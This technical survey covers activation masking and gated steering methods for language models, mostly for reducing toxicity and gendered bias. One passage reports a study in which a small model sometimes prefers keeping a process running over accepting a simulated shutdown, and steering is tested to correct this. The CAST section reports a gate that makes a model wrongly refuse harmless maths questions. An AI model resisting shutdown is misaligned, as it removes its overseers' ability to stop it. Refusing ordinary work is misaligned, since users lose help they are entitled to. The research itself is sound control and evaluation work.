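*CausalDetox* compares two ways of choosing which attention heads to silence in LLaMA-3-8B. One ranks heads using probes, which are small classifiers that predict from a head's output whether a text is toxic. The other ranks them by the probability of necessity and sufficiency, which is the probability that the behaviour occurs if a feature is present and does not occur if it is absent. Silencing the 12 heads that best predicted toxicity raised it by 3.1%, and silencing the top 36 nearly doubled perplexity. Silencing the top heads from the second ranking reduced toxicity by 10.0% with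 12 heads and 16.4% with 36, while perplexity stayed close to normal.

The 3.1% rise is probably noise, because the unmasked model's toxicity score of 0.250 had a reported spread of 0.034, or about 14%. It is safer to conclude that silencing the best detectors had no clear benefit. The contrast was larger in a separate steering experiment, where the same intervention reduced toxicity by 30.9% on the causally ranked heads and by 2.1% on random ones. The causal ranking comes from recorded activations and a linear model, with a correction for context that all heads share, so it rests on assumptions. The masking and steering tests are better reasons to trust it.

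A unit that detects a property can also affect the model's output. Ahmad and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct whether statements were true or false. When they gave a single neuron the activation it had on the opposite version of the statement, the model's preference for the correct answer shrank by 52.7%. They had first noticed this neuron, and similar ones in three other models, because its activations sharply separated true statements from false ones. A high separation score is therefore a good reason to test a unit, but the test has to include masking it.

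### Where gender neurons lie

The choice of score can also change which layers the selected units come from. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (You, Nikeghbal and Diesner, 2026) looks for feed-forward neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B that are specific to feminine, masculine or gender-neutral wording. It scores each neuron for each type of wording by combining the standardised activation difference, the relative difference in means and the difference in the log odds that the neuron is active. A neuron counts as feminine, for example, only if its feminine score is the highest of the three and passes a threshold.

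On the larger of the two datasets, with 6,880 training sentences per category, most of the selected neurons were in the first one to three layers. The number rose slightly in later layers, mainly for neutral wording in Llama. Two earlier selection methods picked more neurons from later layers.

You and colleagues tested the neurons by asking the models to rewrite sentences in a target gender with the neurons for the other two categories silenced. When Llama rewrote sentences from this dataset in the feminine, the mask raised the share of feminine words by 0.89 percentage points and lowered the share of masculine words by 0.33. With one of the earlier selection methods, the share of feminine words fell by 4.37 points and that of masculine words rose by 3.54, the opposite of what the prompt requested. In a sample of outputs, two annotators found the right gender in 99% and 94% of cases with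 the mask, compared with 85% and 87% without it. One also thought the mask made the rewrites less faithful to the original meaning.

The changes in word use are small, and the neutral setting worked poorly. In Llama, the share of neutral words fell by 0.31 points when it should have risen or stayed the same. The prompts already asked for a particular gender, so the mask only changed how well the model complied. Neurons in the first few layers may mostly respond to words such as "she" or "actress". The study is therefore better evidence about where models process gendered wording than about where their stereotypes come from.

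### AurA: dampening in proportion to the score

AurA, the 2024 method for reducing toxic language, takes each neuron's multiplier from its AUROC. Suau and colleagues scored the neurons on 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic sentences from a collection of Wikipedia comments. For each sentence they took the neuron's highest response before the nonlinear function. They considered only linear layers outside attention. For neurons above chance, the multiplier is

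g = 1 − 2(AUROC − 0.5)

Under AurA, a neuron with an AUROC of 0.8 keeps 40% of its response. The neurons that best detected toxicity in the tested models had multipliers of roughly 0.2 to 0.3, so AurA did not silence any neuron completely.

Each model generated 25 continuations for each of 5,000 prompts. The toxicity score is the proportion of prompts for which a classifier judged at least one continuation toxic. In Mistral-7B, the score fell from 0.380 to 0.173, a 2.2-fold reduction, while perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 6.24 to 6.96. The reductions in six other models ranged from 1.3-fold to 2.1-fold. Human annotators also found the continuations about half as toxic on average.

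Perplexity did not capture all the side effects. Falcon-7B's score on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, fell from 38.2% to 22.7%. Part of the drop came from longer answers being marked wrong, but the score still fell by about nine percentage points under more lenient scoring.

Suau and colleagues also compared AurA with simpler masks on MPT-7B, whose perplexity without a mask was 5.98.

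| Mask | Neurons | Reduction in toxicity | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroing | All with AUROC above 0.5 | Not reported | More than 1,000 |
| Zeroing | Best number found by search | 1.1-fold | 0.06 |
| Same dampening for all | All with AUROC above 0.5 | Not reported | More than 1,000 |
| Same dampening for all | Best number found by search | 2.3-fold | 0.92 |
| AurA | All with AUROC above 0.5 | 1.8-fold | 0.34 |

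Most neurons that score above 0.5 are only slightly better than chance at detecting toxicity. Strongly suppressing all of them severely damages the model, whereas AurA barely suppresses the weak ones. Zeroing more than about 2,000 neurons in MPT-7B increased both perplexity and toxicity, while halving their responses worked for up to about 4,000. Uniform dampening reduced toxicity more than AurA did, but it raised perplexity more and required a search for both the number of neurons and the multiplier.

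In Mistral-7B, however, zeroing beat AurA on both measures, reducing toxicity 3.7-fold and raising perplexity by only 0.54. In Llama 2, zeroing also reduced toxicity more than AurA for about the same perplexity, but it lowered average accuracy on common-sense questions by about four points. Suau and colleagues suspect that the gated feed-forward layers in these two models explain the difference, though they did not test this. The comparison also favours zeroing somewhat, because they searched for the best number of neurons to zero in each model but did not tune AurA. Still, a developer can't assume that dampening will work better in a new model.

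### Zeroing, dampening, replacing and clamping

| Form of suppression | New activation | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroing | 0 | Zero may be far from the unit's usual values |
| Dampening | g × a, with g between 0 and 1 | May leave too much of the behaviour in place |
| Replacement by a mean | The unit's average on ordinary text | Keeps the unit's average effect |
| Negative clamping | A fixed negative value | Can push later layers well outside their normal range |

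For some units, zero is an extreme value rather than the absence of a signal. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that up to four values in LLaMA2-7B's hidden state are thousands of times larger than the rest. They appear in two fixed coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. The largest averages about 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, while the median magnitude is about 0.2.

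Zeroing these four values at the layer where they first appear made perplexity infinite and cut average accuracy on five question-answering tasks from 68.95% to 36.75%. Replacing them with their averages left perplexity on Wikipedia text at 5.47 and accuracy at 68.94%. Zeroing the same number of typical activations had no effect. The massive activations hardly vary with the input, so they act as constants that later layers rely on. For example, attention in those layers concentrates on the tokens where they occur.

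During training, later layers adapt only to the activations that earlier layers produce. For the largest massive activation, zero is about 18 standard deviations from the mean. When a layer receives such an unusual input, its output can be unusual too, and the error can grow from layer to layer.

The same problem can occur on a smaller scale with ordinary units. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on true statements and 1 on false ones. The midpoint, 2, carries no information about which kind of statement the model is reading. Zero is lower than the usual value for false statements, so zeroing the neuron sends an exaggerated "false" signal on every input. Ahmad and colleagues express this as a dose

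λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

where v is the new activation, m is the midpoint, and Δ is the activation on the opposite statement minus the original one. Leaving the neuron alone gives λ = 1, the midpoint gives 0, and the value from the opposite statement gives −1. In the example, zeroing the neuron on a true statement gives −2. Zeroing therefore delivers a different dose to each pair of statements, and the researcher doesn't choose it. Replacement by a mean lands near the midpoint on average if the two kinds of statement are equally common, but it can miss the midpoint for individual pairs.

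For units that are always active, replacing the activation with its mean is safer than setting it to zero. For units that are usually inactive, the mean is close to zero, so the choice makes little difference. The mean has to come from ordinary text, because averaging over toxic text as well would add some of the toxic signal to every input.

Negative clamping not only removes a signal but also pushes against the behaviour. A ReLU neuron never has a negative activation in normal use, so a negative value gives the later layers an input they don't normally receive. Neurons in gated layers can be negative naturally, and a small negative value may be harmless there. None of these studies compares negative clamping directly with the milder forms, but results from strong steering suggest caution. On one dataset, *CausalDetox* reports that raising the steering strength from 2 to 5 on 18 heads in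 Mistral-7B cut the toxicity score from 0.289 to 0.046. However, perplexity rose from 9.5 to 71.8, and the fluency rating fell from 1.79 to 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 2. Incoherent text is rarely toxic, so a low toxicity score can result from the model no longer producing coherent text.

### SADI: scaling by the input's own activation

Masks can also strengthen units that support a wanted behaviour. SADI, from Wang, Yang and Peng (2025), in *Semantics-Adaptive Activation Intervention for LLMs via Dynamic Steering Vectors*, computes the activation difference between good and bad answers at the last token. It marks the K elements with the largest differences with a 1 in a mask M and changes the activations A to

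A′ = A + δ(A ⊙ M)

With δ = 0.5, SADI adds 1.0 to a selected neuron with an activation of 2.0, but only 0.1 to one with an activation of 0.2. The paper's title describes the steering vector as dynamic because the amount added depends on the activation. But the formula multiplies every selected element by 1 + δ regardless of the input, so SADI is closer to a fixed mask with multipliers above 1 than to an adaptive mask. The paper uses positive values of δ, which strengthen the selected elements. Suppressing them would require a δ between −1 and 0.

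Wang, Yang and Peng tested SADI on LLaMA2-7B-Chat with three kinds of unit. Scaling attention heads raised average accuracy on seven multiple-choice tasks from 64.85% to 70.08%, compared with 68.42% for the better of two fixed steering methods. Scaling feed-forward neurons reduced the toxicity score on ToxiGen, a set of prompts about minority groups, from 49.71 to 17.14. Scaling hidden-state coordinates was less reliable, giving one of the best results on a cause-and-effect task but lowering accuracy on a story-completion task from 65.06% to 55.99%.

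Scaling also preserves the sign of an activation. If a selected element is usually positive on good answers but is −0.5 on the current input, amplifying it moves it further from the good examples. A steering vector would at least move it in the intended direction.

### Choosing the smallest dose that works

AurA derives the strength of the mask from a formula. A developer can instead try several strengths and keep the weakest one that has the desired effect. Davaripour (2026), in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*, did this with a steering vector rather than a mask. The model chose between accepting a simulated shutdown (STOP) and leaving a process running (KEEP). If a classifier detected a shutdown scenario and the model preferred KEEP, the program tried steering strengths of 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.10 and then 0.20 times the length of the hidden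 state.

The program accepted the first suppression strength that changed the answer to STOP, lowered the probability of KEEP and left enough probability on the two valid answers. The last condition rules out cases where the answer becomes STOP only because the model has shifted probability towards unrelated words. If no strength met all three conditions, the program used the original output.

The policy changed only 2 of the 84 eligible cases in the held-out test. In both, the model had already chosen STOP when the same options appeared in the opposite order, so its preference for KEEP was weak. On the unrelated control tasks, the classifier wrongly flagged 8 of 96 cases, but no answers changed. This may be largely because the acceptance rule requires a change from KEEP to STOP, and the control tasks don't have those answers.

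The same procedure would work with a mask. A developer could try multipliers of 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0 and stop at the first one that reaches the target without exceeding a perplexity limit. For a fixed mask, a single search on development data is enough. Searching again for every input requires extra model runs and a success test that a program can apply immediately. Such a test is easy when the answer is one of two letters, but for a long reply the program would have to generate and classify several versions. Each extra strength tried also adds a chance of succeeding by luck, so for a fair comparison, random units or directions should get the same number of attempts.

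### Units that a model cannot lose

Some units are essential to everything a model does. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched for them in 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights. They added random noise to the input 100 times, ranked the units by how much their activations changed, and silenced them in that order until perplexity rose at least tenfold. This took 3 to 45 units, depending on the model. In Gemma-7B, silencing three units raised perplexity from about 10 to 6 × 10²¹. Three models with 70 to 72 billion weights scored zero on all seven benchmarks after losing three to seven units each.

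These units work as a group. Llama-3.2-1B has four of them and a normal perplexity of 17.9. Silencing any one raised perplexity to at most 18.5, and silencing any three raised it to at most 24.9, but silencing all four raised it to 1.6 million. A developer who tests units one at a time would therefore see little damage from any of them. Developers who use common selection scores may also miss these units. When Qin and colleagues ranked units by activation size or by gradient, silencing the top 1,000 caused only modest damage.

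Most of the critical units are outputs of W_down, the coordinates of the vector that a feed-forward layer adds to the hidden state. Neurons in the middle of the layer were less dangerous to mask in the three small models where researchers compared the two. But *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) found that masking five units inside the feed-forward layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B made it output only end-of-text tokens. Collapse in InstructBLIP, a model of similar size, required masking at least 1,200. Fragility varies so much between models that a mask's safety in one is little evidence that it is safe in another.

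The critical units may overlap with the massive activations. Qin and colleagues argue that the critical units are not just numerical outliers, because the collapse was almost identical at three levels of numerical precision. That rules out rounding errors but not the overlap, since a unit can carry a massive activation at any precision. *House of Cards* (2024) traces massive activations to the intermediate values of a feed-forward layer, so masking ordinary neurons could disturb them indirectly. Changing massive activations is not always harmful, however, as *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports better performance on several tasks after loosening the rigid hidden-state pattern they create.

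Before choosing a mask, a developer can run the model on ordinary text and exclude any coordinate whose magnitude is above 100 and around 1,000 times the median or more, which is Sun and colleagues' rough definition of a massive activation. Massive activations often appear at the first token, so it needs particular care. Critical units tend to lie in the outermost layers, and You and colleagues found most of their gender neurons in the earliest ones, so a mask on gendered wording may need closer checking than one in the middle of the network. Whichever units are chosen, the developer has to test the complete mask, including any units added later.

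### Later layers that offset the mask

Silencing a unit can have less effect than its direct contribution suggests, because later layers offset part of the change. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers disabled one attention layer, another often compensated. It also found that late feed-forward layers lower the score of whichever token currently ranks highest. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured compensation for individual attention heads, including in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of text. Many heads in later layers showed it, but the compensation was imperfect.

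Ahmad and colleagues propose that self-repair happens because some later units always oppose the signal, and oppose it less when the signal weakens. This is simpler than the explanation the name suggests, that the model reacts to damage. Suppose neuron B in the earlier example is in a later layer than A and is active partly because of A. If silencing A lowers B's activation from 0.5 to 0.1, B's push against the insulting word shrinks from 0.2 to 0.04. The gap between the two words is then 0.16 instead of 0, which gives the insulting word a probability of 0.54 instead of 0.50 without any backup switching on.

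To test this explanation, the researchers changed the key true/false neurons in small steps and measured how much 81 later units contributed to the answer. As long as the key neurons stayed within their natural range, the contributions of 68 units changed in rough proportion to the size of the intervention. Of these, 52 opposed the original signal and 16 reinforced it. If a unit had switched on in response to damage, its contribution would have stayed flat and then jumped. In Gemma-2-9B, the researchers weakened and then reversed the key neurons' signal, going well beyond the natural range. As they did so, one later neuron went from reducing the score gap in favour of the correct answer by 2.1 to increasing it by 3.9.

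This is fairly strong evidence for the explanation in one setting, where the model answers true or false in a single token. Ahmad and colleagues chose the later units because their output vectors promoted or suppressed words related to truth, so the ratio of opposing to reinforcing units may not hold elsewhere. It is unknown whether the same pattern holds when a model writes long replies.

If it does hold, dampening a unit will also trigger compensation, though less of it, and adding up the direct effects of the selected units will often overstate the mask's effect. But in models with two key neurons, changing both by a small amount moved the later units more than the two separate changes added together. A developer therefore has to set the strength by running the model with the whole mask in place, and set it again whenever the list of units changes.

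## Deciding when the mask acts

Once a developer has chosen the units and their multipliers, the mask can stay on all the time or a gate can turn it on when it is needed. A gate's output is a strength s, where 0 leaves the model alone and 1 applies the full mask. If the full mask multiplies a unit by g, the gated mask multiplies it by

1 − s(1 − g)

A neuron with g = 0.25 keeps its whole activation when s is 0, a quarter of it when s is 1, and 70% when s is 0.4. Most published gates control a steering vector rather than a mask. A mask can use the same rules for when to act, but it may not produce the same results.

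### Requests, tokens and units

A per-request gate evaluates the prompt once and sets the mask's strength for the whole reply. This is simple and keeps behaviour consistent, but the prompt may not indicate what the reply will contain. In *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave Mistral-7B the fragment "So, I'm starting to think she's full", which contains no insult, and the model completed it with profanity. A gate that screened for toxic prompts could easily have missed this one.

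A per-token gate recomputes the mask's strength at every step, so it can adjust the mask as the reply develops. But it can act too late, because the words that trigger it are already in the text and their keys and values are in the KV cache.

A per-unit gate determines separately for each unit whether the mask acts on it at the current token. Developers can combine it with a broader gate that sets the mask's overall strength.

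Some systems fall between these levels. Nadeem and colleagues' dialogue system updates its bias score every turn, and DSG, a method for withholding hazardous knowledge, makes one decision per sequence.

### CAST: a threshold on one direction

Lee and colleagues use CAST (Conditional Activation Steering) to add a refusal vector only for chosen kinds of prompt. CAST represents each kind by a condition vector c. To find c for harmful requests, they generated 4,050 harmful prompts in 45 categories and paired each with a harmless instruction. They averaged the hidden states over all the tokens of each prompt and took the first principal component, the direction along which these averages vary most.

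During generation, CAST projects the hidden state h onto c and measures the cosine similarity between h and its projection. The rule is

h′ = h + f αv, where f = 1 if cos(h, proj_c h) > θ, and f = 0 otherwise

Here v is the refusal vector, α its strength and θ the threshold. Suppose h is (3, 4) and c is (1, 0). The projection of h onto c is (3, 0), and its similarity to h is 3/5 = 0.6, so steering turns on if the threshold is 0.5. A hidden state of (−3, 4) also scores 0.6, because its projection becomes (−3, 0). The score therefore measures how much of the hidden state lies along the condition direction, regardless of which way it points. In practice, Lee and colleagues also pass the projection through a smooth squashing function (tanh) before comparing it with h.

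A grid search picks the layer, the threshold and whether the gate fires above or below that threshold. An operator can join several conditions with "or", for example to refuse both hate speech and adult content. They can also invert a condition, for example to refuse everything that is not about legal advice.

Lee and colleagues describe a condition that either the prompt or the generated text can trigger, after which the vector stays on for all later steps. But *C-ΔΘ* (2026), which uses CAST as a baseline, follows the official implementation and checks the condition only while the model processes the prompt, so the vector is either on or off for the whole response. The paper also limits the search to the first 15 layers, or the first half of a shallower model.

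A threshold that separates the developer's two sets of examples can fail badly on a third kind of input. In *ALTSTEER*, Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) ran CAST on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the layer and threshold that CAST's grid search recommended. Many harmless mathematics questions landed on the wrong side of the threshold. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 74.6% to 0.4%, and with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct it fell from 82.9% to 1.1%. The Llama model's compliance on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, fell much less, from 93.6% to 87.6%.

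Kwon and colleagues tested CAST as a competitor to their own method. Adding mathematics problems to the ordinary examples might have prevented much of this, but a developer can't list every kind of ordinary input in advance.

*ALTSTEER*'s own gate takes the cosine between the hidden state at the last prompt token and the model's refusal direction, averages it over all layers, and activates if the average is positive. With this gate, Llama's accuracy on GSM8K was 74.3%. The gate detects the model's tendency to refuse rather than harmful content. That suits *ALTSTEER*'s aim of making refusals more constructive by adding explanations and safe alternatives. The gate would probably be a poor guard against requests that the model does not detect as harmful, since the model does not tend to refuse them.

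### DSAS: a sliding scale for each token

Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, replace the hard threshold with a probability. Their method, DSAS, trains a small logistic classifier, or probe, at each layer where it intervenes. For a token with hidden state t, the probe outputs

s(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ·t + b))

where the vector θ and the number b come from training. DSAS then mixes the original hidden state with the steered one, T(t), in those proportions:

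(1 − s(t)) t + s(t) T(t)

If T is a mask instead of a steering method, each unit's multiplier becomes 1 − s(1 − g), as above.

The probe learns to separate examples of the unwanted behaviour from a control set of inputs that the intervention should leave alone. The control set can differ from the examples of wanted behaviour. For example, if the aim is to make the model refuse certain requests, the wanted examples are refusals, but the control set has to contain ordinary text of every kind. Otherwise the gate could treat any text that is not a refusal as needing correction.

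Training examples rarely come with labels for individual tokens, so Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues train the probe on the average hidden state of each sentence. During generation they apply it to the hidden states of single tokens, which vary more than averages do. They report that the probe's probabilities are still well calibrated.

Scaling the mask's strength by the probe's probability avoids sudden switches, but the strength seldom reaches zero. If the probe gives ordinary tokens a probability of 0.03, the mask acts on them at 3% of full strength. A probe that has learned nothing outputs about 0.5 for every input, so the mask always acts at about half strength. The developer can avoid this by skipping layers where the probe is inaccurate.

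The probes are trained on unmodified hidden states, but during generation each one receives a hidden state that earlier layers may already have steered. If the earlier steering worked, the later probe gives a lower score and the intervention weakens, which limits overcorrection. With a mask, this could also make a later gate miss the behaviour, if masking at an early layer removes the signal the gate relies on but not the behaviour itself.

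A variant of DSAS trains the gate and the steering together. Without a penalty for changing the control examples, nothing in training kept the gate off, and it learned a strength close to 1 for every input.

### A gated intervention close to a mask

Singh and colleagues tested a per-token gate on something nearer to a mask on activations. They computed how the probability of toxic tokens changes with the final hidden state and used these gradients to find 1,024 directions linked to toxicity. The intervention is

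h − βPh

where P picks out the part of the hidden state that lies along those directions. This multiplies the component along each direction by 1 − β and leaves the rest unchanged, so it works like a fixed mask on directions instead of individual coordinates. In the gated version, a logistic classifier on the final hidden state predicts whether the next token is likely to be toxic, and the intervention acts only if it is.

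| Intervention on Mistral-7B | Toxicity | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.39% | 7.71 |
| Last layer, always on | 31.39% | 9.19 |
| Layers 15 to 31, always on, weaker | 32.73% | 8.49 |
| Last layer, gated | 28.60% | 8.58 |

The gated version reduced toxicity more than the always-on version and had lower perplexity. Its slightly larger β could explain some of the extra reduction in toxicity. The lower perplexity is stronger evidence for the gate, since a larger β without a gate would normally raise perplexity. But weakening the intervention and spreading it over many layers kept perplexity about as low without a gate. Across the other models, perplexity varied more with the gate than with the always-on versions.

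Perplexity also indirectly measures false alarms. If the gate had never fired on Wikipedia text, perplexity would have stayed at 7.71. Very little of that text is toxic, so most of the rise to 8.58 probably comes from false alarms.

### GAPS: a decision for each unit

CAST and DSAS decide when to steer, but once they act they apply the whole steering vector. Some coordinates of the hidden state carry no information about the behaviour, and others may already have suitable values, so changing either kind alters the model for no benefit. Gated Activation steering via Posterior and Separability (GAPS), by Fereidouni and colleagues, adds two gates that work on individual coordinates.

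The first gate is fixed. It uses each coordinate's AUROC, the score for how well its values separate unwanted examples from wanted ones, and keeps the coordinate only if the score is too far from 0.5 to be a chance result. If a coordinate carries no information, its measured AUROC varies around 0.5 with standard deviation

σ₀ = √((N₁ + N₂ + 1) / (12 N₁N₂))

where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of examples on the two sides. With 700 on each side, σ₀ is 0.0154. GAPS requires a distance of seven standard deviations, so it keeps coordinates with an AUROC below about 0.39 or above about 0.61. Low scores count because a coordinate can signal the unwanted behaviour by taking smaller values than usual.

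This test shows only that a coordinate carries some information, which may be very little. For toxicity, Fereidouni and colleagues used 5,000 examples in each group. At that sample size, the same formula keeps every coordinate that scores outside roughly 0.46 to 0.54, including many that separate the groups only slightly.

The second gate is live, meaning that it runs again at every generated token. For each coordinate, GAPS stores the mean and variance of its values on unwanted examples and on wanted ones, and treats both sets of values as Gaussian, or bell-shaped. If the two kinds of text are equally common, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that the current value x came from unwanted text:

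P(unwanted | x) = p(x | unwanted) / (p(x | unwanted) + p(x | wanted))

The gate lets the steering through if this probability is above one half.

A coordinate might average 3 on unwanted text and 1 on wanted text, with a standard deviation of 1 on both. If its current value is 2.5, the density is proportional to e^−0.125, or 0.88, for unwanted text and e^−1.125, or 0.32, for wanted text. The probability that the value comes from unwanted text is 0.88/(0.88 + 0.32), or 0.73, so GAPS steers the coordinate. At 1.5 the probability is 0.27, and GAPS leaves the coordinate alone. The cutoff is 2, halfway between the means.

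Even this coordinate, with an AUROC of 0.92, misclassifies 16% of the values in each group. A coordinate with an AUROC of 0.61, which barely passes the fixed gate with 700 examples, would misclassify about 42% if its spread were equal in both groups. Most individual decisions from coordinates near the fixed gate's limit are therefore only slightly more accurate than chance. GAPS relies on many such decisions together and on the broader gate that switches the steering on.

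When the spreads are unequal, GAPS can push a value further from the wanted average. Suppose the standard deviation on unwanted text is 2 instead of 1. The gate then fires above 2.24 and below −1.57, because very low values are more likely under the wider distribution. The steering vector points from the unwanted mean towards the wanted one, which is downwards here, so GAPS would push a value of −2 further down even though it is already below the wanted average.

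The full update is

h ← h + α s(h) (m_fixed ⊙ m_live) ⊙ v

where s(h) comes from CAST or DSAS, and the two masks m contain a 0 or 1 for each coordinate. GAPS therefore masks the steering vector, not the activations.

Fereidouni and colleagues tested GAPS on Gemma-3 4B and Qwen-3 1.7B with 500 toxic prompts and ten continuations of each. For every method, they tried a range of steering strengths and reported the lowest toxicity within fixed limits on capability loss. Perplexity could rise by at most 5%, and the probability of the correct option on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, could fall by at most 3%. The table gives the percentage of toxic continuations, which was 6.52% for Gemma and 6.42% for Qwen without steering.

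| Gates on single coordinates | Gemma, CAST | Gemma, DSAS | Qwen, CAST | Qwen, DSAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.70 | 3.52 | 3.56 | 4.06 |
| Fixed gate only | 2.78 | 2.06 | 3.20 | 3.18 |
| Live gate only | 3.06 | 1.26 | 2.16 | 1.86 |
| Both (GAPS) | 2.14 | 0.48 | 2.12 | 2.32 |

The best result was 24 toxic continuations out of 5,000 (0.48%), compared with 176 for DSAS alone. The gates probably help by not using the budget on coordinates that don't need to move, which leaves room for stronger steering on the others. The gain was smaller in Qwen, where adding the fixed gate to the combination of DSAS and the live gate slightly increased toxicity.

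Fereidouni and colleagues tuned the threshold of seven standard deviations on the same Gemma and DSAS setup that gave the best result, which favours GAPS a little. But thresholds from 5 to 9 all gave toxicity between 0.40% and 0.70%, so tuning doesn't explain the advantage over DSAS. GAPS also made the models mention a chosen concept, such as football or babies, less often. In Qwen with DSAS, mentions fell to 59% of their normal rate with GAPS and 66% without it.

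They also tried a simpler live gate that fires whenever a value lies within 2.5 standard deviations of the unwanted mean. It did worse than the Bayesian gate in all eight combinations of model, task and broader gate. In the example above, the simpler gate would fire on any value from 0.5 to 5.5, a range that includes most of the coordinate's values on wanted text.

The assumption that both kinds of text are equally common is unrealistic for most deployed models. Fereidouni and colleagues suggest a lower prior probability for unwanted text where most inputs are harmless, but leave testing this to future work. If one token in a thousand came from unwanted text, the cutoff in the example would rise from 2 to 5.45, and the coordinate would hardly ever reach it even on unwanted text. A single coordinate provides too little evidence to overcome such a low prior, so the low prior makes more sense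 in the broader gate, which uses the whole hidden state.

The live gate could also control a mask, dampening a unit only when its current value looks unwanted. None of these experiments tested that.

### LLM-CAS: a learned controller

In *LLM-CAS*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a controller to choose both the units and what to do to them. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to prefer those that earn a reward. The reward was higher for answers that had fewer false statements and were more relevant and fluent.

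The controller first picks one of several functional groups of neurons, such as a group linked to language. It then picks a type of change, such as zeroing, scaling or adding noise, and its size. Each group has a learned mask that is the same for every input. LLM-CAS multiplies this mask by a score for how much each neuron matters to the current input, computed with a method such as integrated gradients, so the final mask varies with the input.

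Zhang and colleagues tested the system on LLaMA2-7B-Chat with four multiple-choice tasks. Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), one of the methods they compared it with, adds the same steering vector to every input.

| Method | StoryCloze | SST-2 | BoolQ | Winogrande | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 65.06 | 88.63 | 70.52 | 50.91 | 68.78 |
| CAA | 74.65 | 91.16 | 74.98 | 52.64 | 73.36 |
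| LLM-CAS | 76.04 | 91.30 | 74.47 | 52.90 | 73.68 |
| LLM-CAS with a random mask | 70.20 | 86.73 | 67.10 | 51.32 | 68.84 |

On these tasks, adapting to the input gave LLM-CAS little advantage over CAA, the best fixed method. LLM-CAS raised average accuracy by 4.9 points and CAA raised it by 4.6. Most of the difference comes from StoryCloze, where the model picks the ending of a short story, and CAA did better on BoolQ.

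The random mask removed almost all of the gain, so the choice of neurons matters. But this comparison replaces both the learned mask and the adjustment to each input, so it can't show how well a fixed version of the learned mask would have done.

These tasks may also be a poor test of a gate. Every question calls for the same kind of improvement, so an intervention that is always on has few ordinary inputs to damage. A gate is more useful when most inputs should be left alone. The controller also uses quality scores for the model's unmodified answer, so a deployed system would need some way to score answers without knowing which ones are correct.

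### When target inputs are rare

On most deployed models, the inputs that a mask is meant for are a small minority. Suppose an operator receives 100,000 requests, of which 100 are targets, and the gate detects 95% of targets and fires wrongly on 5% of ordinary inputs. It fires correctly 95 times and wrongly 4,995 times, so fewer than 2% of its firings are correct. In general, if π is the share of targets, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of correct firings is

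πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

| False-alarm rate | Correct firings | Wrong firings | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| 1% | 95 | 999 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 10 | 90% |

Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% removes about 4,900 wrong firings, but the gate is still wrong about half the time it fires. Raising the detection rate from 95% to 100% would add only five correct firings.

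This problem often doesn't show up in published tests because they contain a much higher proportion of targets than real traffic does. Kwon and colleagues report that 95.9% of their gate's firings on Llama-3.1 were correct and that it caught 76.5% of harmful inputs. Another gate they tried, on Qwen, fired on nearly everything and was right 39.4% of the time, so about 39% of the test inputs must have been harmful. These figures imply that the Llama gate fired on about 2.1% of harmless inputs. If one request in a thousand were a target, only about 3.5% of its firings would be correct. The same gate on Qwen had a false-alarm rate of about 0.6%, so about 12% of its firings would be correct at the same target rate.

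Whether this matters depends on what a false alarm does. An operator gains from masking an input when the probability that it is a target, p, satisfies

pB > (1 − p)C

where B is the benefit of masking a target and C is the harm of masking an ordinary input. If B is 99 times C, masking is worthwhile whenever p is above 1%, and even the gate with 4,995 false alarms does more good than harm overall. That could be true of a mild mask that slightly changes the wording of a reply. It would not be true of an intervention like CAST's, where a false alarm can turn a correct answer to a mathematics question into a refusal.

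A gate with a 5% false-alarm rate leaves 95% of the 99,900 ordinary requests unmasked, while a fixed mask acts on all of them. Even a poor gate can therefore be much better than none, provided the mask does not have to be stronger to make up for the gate's misses.

Per-token gates have many more chances to fire. If a gate fires wrongly on 0.1% of ordinary tokens, independently each time, then 39% of 500-token replies contain at least one false alarm. Each false alarm affects a single step and may change nothing visible, but if it changes the chosen word, the rest of the reply continues from that word. An operator should therefore state the false-alarm rate both per token and per reply.

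### Abstaining on unfamiliar inputs

A gate trained to tell toxic sentences from polite ones will also score a page of algebra, which is like neither, and the score may be high even though the page isn't toxic. An abstaining gate first checks whether the input resembles the examples used to build the intervention, and weakens or turns off the intervention if it does not.

*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) describes two such gates in a steering method called COBRAS. Both compute a steering strength from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt and keep it for the whole reply.

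The support gate scores how close the prompt is to the examples of wanted and unwanted behaviour. It then compares this score with those of a reference set of familiar prompts. Let r be the share of reference prompts that are closer to the examples than the current prompt is. The strength is

s = min(1, (1 − r)/(1 − p))

where p is a setting called coverage. With p = 0.8, a prompt with r = 0.7 gets full strength and one with r = 0.9 gets half. A prompt that is further away than every reference prompt gets none.

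The second gate is simpler and works with other steering methods. It measures the distance ρ from the prompt to its 32nd-nearest unwanted example and sets

s = 1 / (1 + (ρ/ρ_ref)²⁰⁰)

where ρ_ref is a reference distance. The large exponent makes this nearly a switch. A prompt 1% closer than the reference distance gets a strength of 0.88, and one 1% further away gets 0.12.

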